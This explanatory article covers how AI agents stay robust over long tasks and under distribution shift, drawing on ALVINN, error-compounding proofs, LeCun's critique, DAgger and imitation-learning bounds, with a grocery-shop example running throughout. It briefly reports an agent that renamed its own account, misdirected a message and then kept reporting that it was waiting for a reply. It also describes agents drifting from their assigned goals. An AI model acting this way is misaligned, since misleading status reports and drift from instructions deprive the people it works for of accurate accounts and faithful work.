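# Robustness of AI agents over long sequences of decisions when conditions change

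## Agents, horizons and distribution shift

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Unlike a program that answers a single question, an agent may make hundreds or thousands of choices in a row, and each choice affects the circumstances of the next. The agent's mistakes can therefore lead it into situations that its training did not prepare it for, and the world can also change while it is still working. Researchers have studied these two problems since at least the late 1980s, at first in vehicles and robots and now mostly in agents built on large language models, which are neural networks that read and produce text.

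The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and compares two current definitions. OpenAI's is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's requires that language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The broader definition given above covers both, as well as systems that handle no language, such as a steering network in a van. Including such systems is useful because a good part of the theory grew out of them.

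### The loop, in a small shop

Suppose an agent orders stock for a small grocery shop. Every evening it reads the till records, suppliers' messages and delivery notes (observation), works out how much of each item is left (inference), decides what to buy (decision) and sends an order (action). The next evening it reads new records, which show whether the goods arrived and what customers bought.

The *state* is the actual condition of everything that affects the task, such as the cartons of milk on the shelf, the lorry on the road and the neighbourhood's demand for milk. The agent never sees all of it, a limitation called *partial observation*. For example, the till records the eleven cartons sold but not the two that leaked. The standard mathematical treatment gives the agent a *belief*, a probability for each state the world might be in, which it updates after every observation. A *policy*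 is the rule, usually learned, that an agent uses to turn what it has observed into an action. In *DESPOT* (2016), a paper on planning under partial observation, a policy is a mapping from beliefs to actions. "Order six cartons whenever the estimate falls below four" is a crude policy.

A *trajectory* is the full sequence of observations and actions in one run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also includes the states, writing the sequence as x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁ and so on, where x is a state, a an action and o the observation that follows. A log normally holds only the actions and observations, so anyone who studies a failed run has to infer the states, much as the agent did.

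If the shop's agent runs on a language model, the *context* is the text the model can read when it produces its next output, and the *harness* is the software that builds this context, runs the tools and handles retries and memory. If the harness drops last Tuesday's delivery note from the context, even a very capable model cannot use it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, uses "agent" for the model and its prompting and counts the harness separately, while Wang, Wen and colleagues count model and harness together as the agent. The wider usage suits questions about whether the shop stays in stock, since a failure in either part can leave a shelf empty. Chen and colleagues also warn against treating a long task, a long context and a long memory as one thing. A harness that summarises well can let a model with a short context handle a month of ordering, while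 a model with a very long context has almost no memory of earlier days if its context is emptied every morning.

### What counts as long

The *horizon* of a task is its length, measured in steps, tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), clock time, or the time a human expert would need. These measures often give conflicting results.

The number of steps an agent takes is easy to count but can be a misleading measure of how long a task is. Wang, Wen and colleagues separate the horizon a task requires from the one a run realises, because repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into eighty, as happens when an agent needs four attempts at each. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a task's *intrinsic horizon* as the fewest actions with which an optimal policy could finish it. Finding and buying wireless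 headphones for under $200 on the web has an intrinsic horizon of eight, however many clicks a given agent makes. Agents in trouble produce long runs, so a chart of success against realised steps will make length look like the cause of failure when it is partly the result. The intrinsic horizon avoids this problem, but measuring it requires knowing the optimal policy or having an expert demonstration to stand in for it, which is much harder to get for running a shop than for buying headphones.

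Clock time also mixes the speed of the model with the speed of everything it waits for, and several agents working in parallel can do far more computation in an hour than one agent can. For these reasons *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), a study of automated research, measures the horizon in cumulative tokens, counting both input and output. Rereading can inflate this count. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the history and the model rereads the whole history each time, a hundred steps produce 100,000 tokens of text but about five million input tokens.

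The length of a run, whether counted in actions, turns or minutes, may reveal little about what happened in it. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a released run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but the whole failure came from the renaming and the misdirected message, the only two actions that changed anything outside the agent.

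Human-expert time measures how demanding a task is, not how long the agent takes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses it to report an agent's *time horizon*, which is the human-expert duration of tasks that the agent completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%. By the standard in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand one-hour problems in a row are not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. A month in the shop is one long task, rather than thirty short ones, because each day's order depends on what the previous day's order did.

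Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. The *hazard rate* is the chance that it fails in the next stretch of a task, given that it has succeeded so far. With a constant hazard of 1% per step, an agent gets through a hundred steps about 37% of the time, even though it is no more likely to fail at the last step than at the first. In *compounding error*, early mistakes make later ones more likely or more serious. Success rates can fall with task length in either case, so a falling success rate alone does not show whether errors are compounding.

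### Shift from outside and shift from within

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent was trained or tested on and those it now meets. It is *external* when the world, the tools or the task has changed, for example when the dairy moves its deliveries from Tuesday to Thursday or the supplier redesigns its order form. It is *self-induced* when the agent's own earlier actions caused it. For example, the agent orders sixty cartons of milk when it meant to order six. The back room fills up, the owner halves the price to clear it, and the till then shows a week of milk sales unlike any in its records. The agent treats these sales as demand and orders more.

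Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, make the same distinction by asking whether the shift would have happened without the learner. If a crash predictor is trained on summer data, the roads will still get snowy in winter whether or not it is in use. A collision alarm that works changes its own future data by preventing collisions. Self-induced shift is therefore not a fault in itself, and a good ordering agent also leaves the shop in a new condition.

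Some researchers use the word "shift" more narrowly. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) requires a change in one of the mechanisms that generate the interaction: the starting states, the way observations arise, the way the policy's choices turn into actions, the dynamics of the world, or the reward. If the world works as before but a policy reaches states its training data hardly covered, the problem in the paper's terms is data coverage. The difference is mostly about words, but it matters in practice because a monitor that tracks changes in suppliers, prices and order forms will miss the typing error that started the trouble with the milk.

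The standard illustration is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its later version passed a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels through five intermediate units to thirty output units, representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. It learned by imitation. A person drove for about five minutes at about 4 miles per hour, and training adjusted the network until it matched the person's steering for each image.

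The network learned from a person who drove well, so every image showed the road from the middle of the lane, paired with the correct steering for that position. Once the network took over, a small error would move the van to one side, where the road looked different and no example showed how to get back. The next steering command was then more likely to be wrong too, although the road itself had not changed. Pomerleau had already warned in *ALVINN*, the first paper on the system, that examples of accurate driving would not be enough. When he presented it in 1988, the network still learned from 1,200 simulated road images.

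Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the remedy. Software shifted and rotated each camera image to make fourteen more, showing the road as it would look from up to 1.25 metres to either side or with the van turned by up to six degrees. For each new image, the software calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the point ahead that the driver had been heading for. The trained network drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a nearly identical scheme. Neither paper reports a run without the extra images, so the case for them rests on a good argument rather than a measured difference. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) starts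 from the result that, in the worst case, the mistakes of a system trained by imitation can grow with the square of the number of steps. Pomerleau's remedy also depended on knowing the camera's position, which let him compute what the road would look like after an error. Learning what a shop's records look like after a bad order requires simulating the shop or letting the bad order happen.

The same van encountered external shift on a dirt road with a ditch along one side. The network drove well when the ditch was on its right, but swerved from side to side on the way back, when the ditch was on its left. Pomerleau found that the network had learned only weak detectors for the road and had relied on the ditch.

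A change of goal differs from both kinds of shift. If the owner tells the agent to stop stocking alcohol, the task has changed and the agent should comply. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) calls this a task shift, as opposed to a domain shift, which is a change in the environment. In *goal drift*, the agent moves away from its instructions over time although they haven't changed. *Technical Report* (2025) evaluates language-model agents for goal drift. An agent told to keep the shelves full within a budget might, after three weeks of trimming costs, treat low spending as its only goal. It could then leave the shelves empty even if its estimates were perfect and the environment hadn't changed.

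*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent agents running a simulated hedge fund kept to their assigned goal under pressure, but often drifted too when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had drifted. A related weakness is *self-conditioning*, a language model's tendency to make more errors when its own earlier errors are in its context. This is in effect self-induced distribution shift, because the model's errors change the input for its later decisions.

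### Robustness, recovery and consistency

An agent is *robust* if its performance holds when conditions change. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure robustness as accuracy under disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. An agent that is 10% accurate in both conditions scores 1, so the score means little without the ordinary accuracy.

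*Recovery* is the return, after a mistake, to a state from which the task can still succeed. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) study teams of learning agents in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, and use "resilience" to mean coming back from a disturbance of any origin. They test robustness by disturbing the agents throughout a run, and resilience by starting them in an already disturbed state and adding no further disturbance. A power grid, for example, needs robustness against flickering voltage and resilience after a blackout. A policy can have one without the other. Some policies ran steadily under constant noise but failed when started from an unusual state, often because training had seldom included such states, as happened with ALVINN. Recovery also comes in degrees. A shop that clears its surplus milk in two days has recovered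 better than one that takes three weeks. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) measures recovery by the extra work an agent needs to get back to acceptable execution.

*Consistency* means that repeated runs under the same conditions agree. For a task on which an agent succeeds with frequency p, Rabanser and colleagues compute (2p − 1)², which gives 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 0.64 for one that succeeds nine times in ten. An agent that always fails scores 1. This makes sense because predictable failures are easier to work around. If an agent forgets the eggs every week, the shop owner can buy them herself. An agent that forgets a different product each week may do as well on average, but it is much harder to work around.

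### Inferring, computing and pacing

*Inference quality* is how accurately an agent works out the state of the world and of its task from what it has observed, such as whether two cartons of milk are left or twelve. The failures that Wang, Bai and colleagues collect include a database agent that keeps using old column names in its queries after the columns have been renamed, because it never checks the current layout.

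*Decision-time computation* is the reasoning, search or repeated sampling an agent does while acting rather than during training. The shop's agent might simulate the coming week under several possible orders. *DESPOT* describes the basic form, a tree that starts from the current belief and branches with every possible action and every observation that might follow. With three possible orders a day and four possible outcomes for each, the tree has about 36 million branches after a week, so planners cut it off at some depth.

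*Pacing* is the choice, at each point, between thinking more, acting, checking and waiting. The agent that waited 81 turns for Alex Turner paced itself badly. Longer reasoning about when Alex might answer would not have helped, but one look at who had received the message might have. The shop's agent faces the same trade-off. If the milk count is wrong, an hour of planning still produces a wrong order, while asking the owner to look at the shelf takes a minute. But asking about every product every evening would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

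### Kinds of evidence

Proofs can establish what must happen, or the worst that can happen, when stated assumptions hold. Finding out whether a given agent satisfies those assumptions requires observing it.

Controlled experiments test whether a specific change makes a difference. Wang, Bai and colleagues, for instance, lengthen a task by inserting steps that even an optimal policy could not skip. Each result applies only to the change tested. Wibowo and colleagues conclude that good performance under one shift does not establish robustness under others. In more than 82,000 experiments, Li and colleagues found that policies robust to noise in every agent's actions could fail when a single agent's observations were noisy.

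Records of long runs show where an error entered and who could have noticed it. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs for both. A collection of only failed runs cannot show how often the same errors do no harm.

Success rates by task length show how far agents get and how quickly that is changing, but they come mostly from self-contained tasks with automatic scoring and explain little about causes. Evidence on whether these findings carry over to real customers and suppliers comes only from agents in ordinary use, where nobody holds conditions fixed and often nobody records what would have counted as success.

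## Proofs about how errors accumulate over many steps

The simplest model of a long task assumes that the agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and that a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing T steps is then p^T. With p = 99% and T = 100, this is about 0.37, the figure given earlier for a constant hazard of 1%.

Solving for the number of steps gives the horizon at which success has fallen to a chosen rate s:

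H = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula and draws the optimistic conclusion that the length of task an agent can finish can keep doubling while scores on short tasks flatten. At s = 50%, an agent with p = 99% has a horizon of 69 steps. Raising p to 99.5% gives 138 steps, and 99.9% gives 693. Near p = 1, halving the error rate doubles the horizon, although the improvement from 99% to 99.5% adds only half a percentage point to the score on a single-step test. Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon sharply. The agent with a 50% chance of completing 69 steps can complete only about ten with 90% success, and a 99% chance of completing a hundred steps requires a p of about 99.99%.

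Sinha and colleagues offer the model as an illustration, since it assumes constant accuracy, independent errors and no self-correction. The result depends heavily on independence. Suppose an agent is 99% accurate at each of a hundred steps. If all its errors fall in the same 1% of runs, 99% of runs are flawless, but if every run contains exactly one error, at a random step, none are. Wang and colleagues therefore treat p^T as a baseline and allow that the true figure may be well above or below it.

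### LeCun's argument against language models

The best-known use of this model is an argument against language models. These models are *autoregressive*, meaning they produce one token at a time and compute each from the text so far, including their own output. LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a talk at MIT, let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that such models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He proposed a redesign that would use a learned model of the world to search for good sequences of actions. LeCun (2024) used the slide with this argument again at Harvard, and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that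 he made the same argument in September 2025.

The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three: the error rate e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and errors cannot be undone. At e = 1%, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens, and at 0.1%, about every 700. Language models write correct passages longer than that, so either e is far smaller or an assumption fails. A 50% chance of getting 10,000 tokens right would require an e of about 0.007%, which the formula allows. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

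Read literally, e counts only errors from which no correct answer can follow. If a model writes a wrong sum and corrects it two lines later, the answer as a whole may still be correct, in which case the wrong sum does not count toward e. The value of e could therefore be far below the rate of visible errors, and LeCun's slides give no estimate of it.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that most tokens hardly matter. They separate a small number k of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, from the rest, whose error rate falls towards zero as context accumulates. If k grows only with the logarithm of n, success declines as a power of n, which is much slower than exponential decay, and if k stops growing, the decline stops too. The weak point is that this slower growth of k is a hypothesis. In the measurement they rely on, about 9%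 of tokens in natural text are key tokens, and if that share stayed constant, success would still decay exponentially, only about eleven times more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues call their framework "a synthesis, not a derivation".

In a discussion under the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, one commenter objected that models often write down a wrong estimate, notice it and revise it, so the chance of a correct answer can rise as the text gets longer. Another restated LeCun's worry without the formula, arguing that a model trained on human writing has seen few corrections of the mistakes that models make, so each mistake can take it further from the kind of text it knows how to continue. ALVINN had the same problem. This version of the argument is stronger because it leaves open whether the model can recover, while the formula assumes that it cannot. *The pitfalls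 of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that such snowballing errors account for only part of the worry that a model trained to predict the next token may be unable to plan.

### Adding recovery

Suppose now that an agent on course slips with probability e at each step, and that an agent off course gets back with probability r at each step. Let x be the long-run share of time it spends off course. In the long run departures and returns must balance, so e(1 − x) = rx, and therefore

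x = e / (e + r)

With e = 1% and r = 9%, the agent is off course a tenth of the time. This share doesn't depend on the length of the task, so it is about the same over ten thousand steps as over one thousand. The model fits the grocery shop reasonably well, since a bad week for milk loses money but doesn't end the business. Miranda proposes a chain of this kind as the alternative to LeCun's formula for models that work with a checker, such as software that verifies each line of a proof. The chain and the formula predict different relationships between task length and success rate, but Miranda reports no data that would decide between them.

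If a tenth of slips are impossible to repair and the agent repairs the others in time, a slip rate of 1% per step becomes a fatal rate of 0.1%. Success at a hundred steps is then 0.999^100, or about 0.90, and at a thousand steps it falls to about 0.37, the same as at a hundred steps without repair. With partial recovery, success still decays exponentially, but in this case the same decay takes ten times as many steps. LeCun could therefore be right that the decay is exponential and still be wrong about whether it matters at the task lengths people care about.

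Whether an error is fatal may depend on how quickly the agent finds it. Wang and colleagues model this with three states: clean, contaminated and failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, and a contaminated run recovers with probability r or fails permanently with probability b. With their illustrative values of q = 3% and b = 5%, about 11% of runs survive a hundred steps if there is no recovery. Survival rises to 59% at r = 20% and to 77% at r = 50%, even though the agent makes new errors at the same rate.

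Measured values of r are hard to find. *ReflectPO* (2026), a paper on training agents to recover, ran Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on two benchmarks of multi-turn tool use and used a stronger model to look for errors and repairs. The agent later recovered from about 19% of its erroneous steps. This figure cannot be used as r, because it is the share of errors ever repaired and r is a chance per step. It also comes from one small model. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses a more direct method, fitting a chain of states to logs of agent runs. The chance of success within d steps is then calculated from how often the agent visits each state and how likely it is to succeed from there. The calculation is exact for the fitted chain, but the chain takes no account of a run's past beyond its current state.

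Self-conditioning makes recovery harder. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) illustrates this with a recurrence in which each past error left in the context adds a fixed amount to the chance of another. The average error rate then grows by a constant factor per step. If it starts at 1% and grows by 2% per step, it reaches about 7% by the hundredth step. The paper offers the recurrence as an intuition and does not fit it to data. Because the extra errors occur only after an earlier error, self-conditioning of this kind does not change the chance of a flawless run. It harms only runs that have already gone wrong and might otherwise have recovered.

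An agent can also succeed without recovering from errors if it does enough computation before committing to each step. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyzes a chain in which every error is permanent, but the agent samples each step many times and takes the most common answer. If the correct answer comes up 75% of the time and a single wrong one 25%, a chain of a thousand steps is almost certain to fail without voting. With 93 samples per step, the proof guarantees a failure rate below 1%. A million steps require 148 samples each, because the number of samples grows with the logarithm of the chain's length. The guarantee holds only if the samples are independent and the correct answer is the most common one at every step, by some margin. If an ordering agent misreads a supplier's new packaging the same way every time, it will order wrongly despite the voting.

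### The quadratic bound for imitation

All these models take the error rate as given. An imitator such as ALVINN has one error rate in the expert's situations and possibly a much higher one in the situations its own actions lead to. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) worked out how bad the difference can be.

Ross and Bagnell studied tasks of T steps in which each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. They proved that if a learner chooses a different action from an expert with average probability e in the situations the expert meets, the learner's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²e.

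Until the learner first deviates from the expert, it faces situations like those in the training data, so the measured error rate e applies at each step. Summed over T steps, the probability that it ever deviates is at most Te. After deviating, it may face situations that no demonstration covered, so the proof assumes the worst case, a cost of 1 at every remaining step, which totals at most T. Multiplying this cost by the probability of deviating gives a bound of T²e on the expected cost of deviations.

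With T = 100 and e = 0.01, the bound is 100, which is already the highest possible cost over a hundred steps, so at this error rate it tells us nothing about longer tasks. A tighter proof would not lower the bound, because a learner can reach it. Suppose a learner always gets the first step wrong but would match the expert on the other ninety-nine. Its average error rate on the expert's situations is 1%, but if the first mistake cannot be undone, it fails for the whole run, at a cost of 100.

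Most ways of distributing the same errors do less damage. If the learner errs at a constant 1% per step and can never recover, it loses about 37 steps out of a hundred on average. If it instead copies a yes-or-no value from step to step, with a 1% chance of flipping it each time, a second flip corrects the first by accident, and the value is wrong at about 29 steps on average. The same exact formula applies to an example cited by Ross and colleagues. If an error affects only its own step, the learner loses one step on average. An error rate of 1% over a hundred steps can therefore mean losing 1, 29, 37 or 100 of them, depending on what the errors lead to.

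### DAgger

In 2011, Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. DAgger lets the learner get into the wrong position and asks the expert what to do there, whereas Pomerleau had to calculate what the road would look like from that position.

1. The expert performs the task, and the algorithm records each situation with the expert's action.
2. It trains a policy to imitate those actions.
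3. The new policy performs the task, optionally with the expert taking over for a random share of the steps. That share shrinks towards zero over the rounds.
4. For every situation that comes up, the expert labels the action it would have taken, whoever was actually in control.
5. The algorithm adds these examples to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole collection and returns to the third step.
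6. After a set number of rounds, it keeps the policy that does best on validation runs.

In the shop, the owner would write down her own order every evening, but the agent's order would be the one sent. On the evening after the sixty cartons of milk arrived, she would write "none". This would give the agent an example of what to order when the back room is full. Records of her own ordering could not have included one, because she ordered too carefully to fill the room.

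The guarantee depends on u, the largest extra loss one deviation can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards and finishes the task. If the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself is ε, its total extra loss over T steps is at most uTε. The proof compares a run by the learner with a run by the expert through intermediate runs, in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert does the rest. Neighbouring runs differ in who makes one decision. The learner's decision differs from the expert's with probability ε on average, and adds at most u to the loss when it does. Summing over the T decisions gives the bound.

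If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound is linear in T. With u = 3, T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost is at most 3. If a single mistake can spoil every later step, u may be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. Whether mistakes are recoverable depends on the task and the expert, and no training method can change that.

The two error rates are different quantities, so setting both to 1% flatters DAgger a little. The quadratic bound uses errors in the expert's situations, while the linear one uses errors in the learner's own, which may be stranger and harder. What Ross and colleagues prove is that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an ε close to that of the best available policy on all the situations collected. If no available policy handles those situations well, the guarantee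 is a weak one. DAgger also needs an expert who will answer throughout training, and a setting where the learner can afford to make its mistakes. Ross and colleagues had both in their tests on two video games, a kart race and *Super Mario Bros.*

### When plain imitation is enough

For more than a decade the usual conclusion was that plain imitation suffers from long horizons and interactive training does not. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is too simple. They ask how performance depends on n, the number of demonstrated runs. For an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that imitation loses at most

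8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the task, which they call H, does not appear.

This result depends on several conditions. The learner has to train with the logarithmic loss, which is standard for language models and is lower when the learner gives higher probability to the expert's recorded actions. The expert's policy has to be among the candidate policies. The learner should use one set of parameters for all steps, as a neural network normally does, because otherwise the number of candidates grows very quickly with the length of the task. R must not grow with the length of the task, as when the only reward is for finishing. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals H and the lost reward grows linearly with H, which people had thought possible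 only with interactive training. If the learner also uses a separate policy for each step, the growth is quadratic again.

The result is consistent with the earlier bound. Ross and Bagnell start from an average error rate per step and multiply it by T to bound the chance of any disagreement with the expert in a run. Foster and colleagues estimate that chance directly. Runs by the learner and the expert are identical up to the first disagreement, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is the same whichever of them is acting. The shift from the expert's situations to the learner's therefore adds nothing to the bound. A run with a disagreement can lose at most R. Each demonstration covers a whole run, and when the policy uses the same parameters at every step, all of those steps are evidence about the same policy. The chance of a disagreement can therefore fall with the number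 of demonstrations, n, at a rate that does not depend on the length of the run.

Foster and colleagues also prove that, under these conditions, no interactive method, including DAgger, can do better for every class of policies, even when mistakes are easily recoverable. They still expect interactive training to help in practice, but think the assumptions common in the theory are too coarse to explain when. Their positive result is also weaker if the expert acts partly at random. With rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can then grow with the square of the horizon in the worst case. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's did not widen as the task got longer. Results on text generation were similar but less clear-cut.

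Real systems are most likely to break the condition that the expert's policy is among the candidates the learner can choose from. For example, a small language model may be unable to represent everything a larger one does. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that, in this case, the learner's error relative to the best policy it could represent can grow in proportion to the horizon. It also suggests that efficient changes to next-token training are unlikely to do much better in the worst case.

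### Continuous actions

The argument of Foster and colleagues depends on whether the learner and the expert choose the same action, which is a problem when actions are continuous, like steering angles, rather than discrete, like words. A learner that steers a thousandth of a degree away from the expert at every step disagrees with it in every run, however little the difference matters, so the guarantee provides no useful bound. Analyzing continuous actions requires tracking how the size of an error changes over time.

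*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that an imitation learner's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in *exponentially stable* systems, where the effect of a disturbance dies away quickly, as with a ball in a bowl. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and it also keeps the system stable. In some of these systems, every smooth, deterministic learner makes errors in use that exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, an error that grows by 10% per step is nearly 14,000 times as large after a hundred steps, so a hundredth of a millimetre becomes about 14 centimetres.

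In the proof, the learner faces two possible worlds, each with its own expert, and its demonstrations are insufficient to tell them apart. Each expert's corrections stabilise its own world but would destabilise the other. Both worlds are stable without corrections, so doing nothing would be safe, but it would not imitate either expert. Any smooth policy that imitates the expert well has to make corrections, and in one of the two worlds those corrections make the error grow. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands or random ones led to larger errors at first, but the errors did not build up, and both eventually did better than every learned policy.

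This result applies to agents that learn only from recordings and whose policies are simple in form. Simchowitz and colleagues show that it does not hold for some more complicated policies. These include diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, and action chunking, in which the agent commits to several actions at a time. Knowing how the system responds to actions also helps, as do demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations. Pomerleau's shifted camera images widened that range artificially more than thirty years before the theory. If the system is unstable even when left alone, no method that learns only from demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in errors.

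### Extensions to language-model agents

Training a language model on its own runs often works better in practice than training it on recorded expert runs. The work of Foster and colleagues would suggest that recordings are enough, because language models choose among discrete tokens and are therefore closer to that setting than to the one Simchowitz and colleagues study. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer the explanation that the experts are imperfect. If the learner sees only recordings of a noisy expert and has to match what the expert would do without the noise, the number of recordings it needs can grow exponentially with the horizon. If it can produce its own runs and consult the noisy expert about them, a number that grows polynomially is enough. They prove this for a variant of *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes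 the text and a teacher model scores it token by token. Whether recordings suffice therefore depends heavily on whether the expert is noisy, and the teachers available for language models usually are.

There is some direct evidence that language-model agents drift as the theory suggests. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) maps runs by student and expert agents into a common numerical space and finds that they diverge as a run goes on. In its remedy, the student starts a task and the expert finishes it, so the training data include examples of the expert recovering from the student's mistakes.

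*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the full DAgger algorithm to agents that repair software. At each turn, either the student or a 30-billion-parameter teacher acts, chosen at random. The teacher acts less often as training proceeds, but it labels every turn. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, students of 4 and 8 billion parameters solved 27.3% and 29.8%, which was 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with the best alternative, on-policy distillation. Training on the student's own runs cannot alone explain the gain, because on-policy distillation does that too. The gain may come from the teacher's turns, which keep weak students from spending their early training in hopeless situations. The linear bound does not explain the gain, because it concerns the policy that training eventually finds, and these students still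 failed most tasks.

A model can also learn from corrections without an expert acting in real time. *Projected Distillation* (2026) trains a model on corrected versions of its own answers. It proves that the part of the error bound that comes from drifting away from the model's own behaviour grows linearly with length when the correction changes only a few tokens, but quadratically when it rewrites the whole answer. The model would not have produced a heavily rewritten answer itself, so learning from one resembles learning from recordings of someone else's behaviour.

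High accuracy on single steps also doesn't guarantee success on a long chain. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) constructs, for every length T, a policy that gets the first T − 1 steps of a chain right and the last one wrong. If the training data rarely contain the situation at that last step, the policy's average accuracy on single skills can be nearly perfect while it fails every long chain. Any guarantee for the chain therefore has to include a measure of how well the training data cover the situations that arise along it.

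### Worst cases and typical runs

A worst-case result of this kind shows that at least one system meets the assumptions and still behaves badly, but it doesn't show how common such systems are. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can explode when actions are continuous. The walking robot that Foster and colleagues tested has continuous actions, yet its performance did not get worse on longer tasks. Both findings can be right, because the robot need not resemble the pair of worlds in the proof.

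The quantities in the bounds are often worst cases. DAgger's u, for example, is a maximum over every action in every situation the learner might reach. If a coding agent could delete a database that has no backup, even once in a million runs, u is at least as large as the damage from that deletion. The harm in a typical run depends on the agent's usual mistakes, such as bad edits that a programmer can usually reverse, and may be very small. But an average over many runs can look fine despite a rare irreversible action, so the maximum may be the more relevant number for an agent with access to a company's bank account.

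The theorems about imitation also require an expert to compare the agent with. Reinforcement learning trains an agent on its own runs and rewards it for results, so its error rate in the situations an expert would encounter may be neither available nor relevant. The recovery models still apply to such an agent, but using them requires estimating e, r and the share of fatal slips from its behaviour, and those estimates hold only for the kind of task they came from.

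The imitation bounds cover self-induced shift but not external shift, because they assume that the world responds to actions as it did in training. For example, if the dairy changes its delivery day, an agent that matches its expert's old habits perfectly can still run out of milk.

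## Proofs about acting well when the world has changed

A theorem about a change, such as a dairy moving its delivery day, has to describe both the world the agent prepared for and the one it now faces. Most proofs describe each world as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, rewards and *transition probabilities*, the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. The agent plans with a *model*, its own estimate of the rewards and transition probabilities. External shift can make a previously correct model wrong.

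### Planning with a slightly wrong model

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved that if two decision processes have similar enough rewards and transition probabilities, a policy earns nearly the same in both. They called this the *simulation lemma* and used it to analyze an agent that explores an unknown world. Once the agent has tried every action in a state often enough, it treats the state as known, and the lemma guarantees that plans confined to known states earn about what the agent expects. The lemma applies regardless of why the two processes differ, so one can be a shop as it was in last year's records and the other the same shop today. But the agent can't detect such a change from its counts, because a state it visited a thousand times last year is still treated as known.

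The usual textbook form has a *discount factor* γ, a number below 1 that makes a reward t steps ahead count for γ^t of its full value. The *effective horizon* is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps when γ is 0.99. Suppose that each step earns between 0 and 1, that the model has the rewards right, and that in any state it assigns at most a share m of the probability to the wrong next states. Its estimate of a policy's value is then off by at most

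γm / (1 − γ)²

The horizon is squared for much the same reason as in the quadratic bound for imitation. The model can mispredict at any of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, and each misprediction can spoil about as many later steps. A reward error affects only its own step, so the total loss from reward errors grows only in proportion to the horizon.

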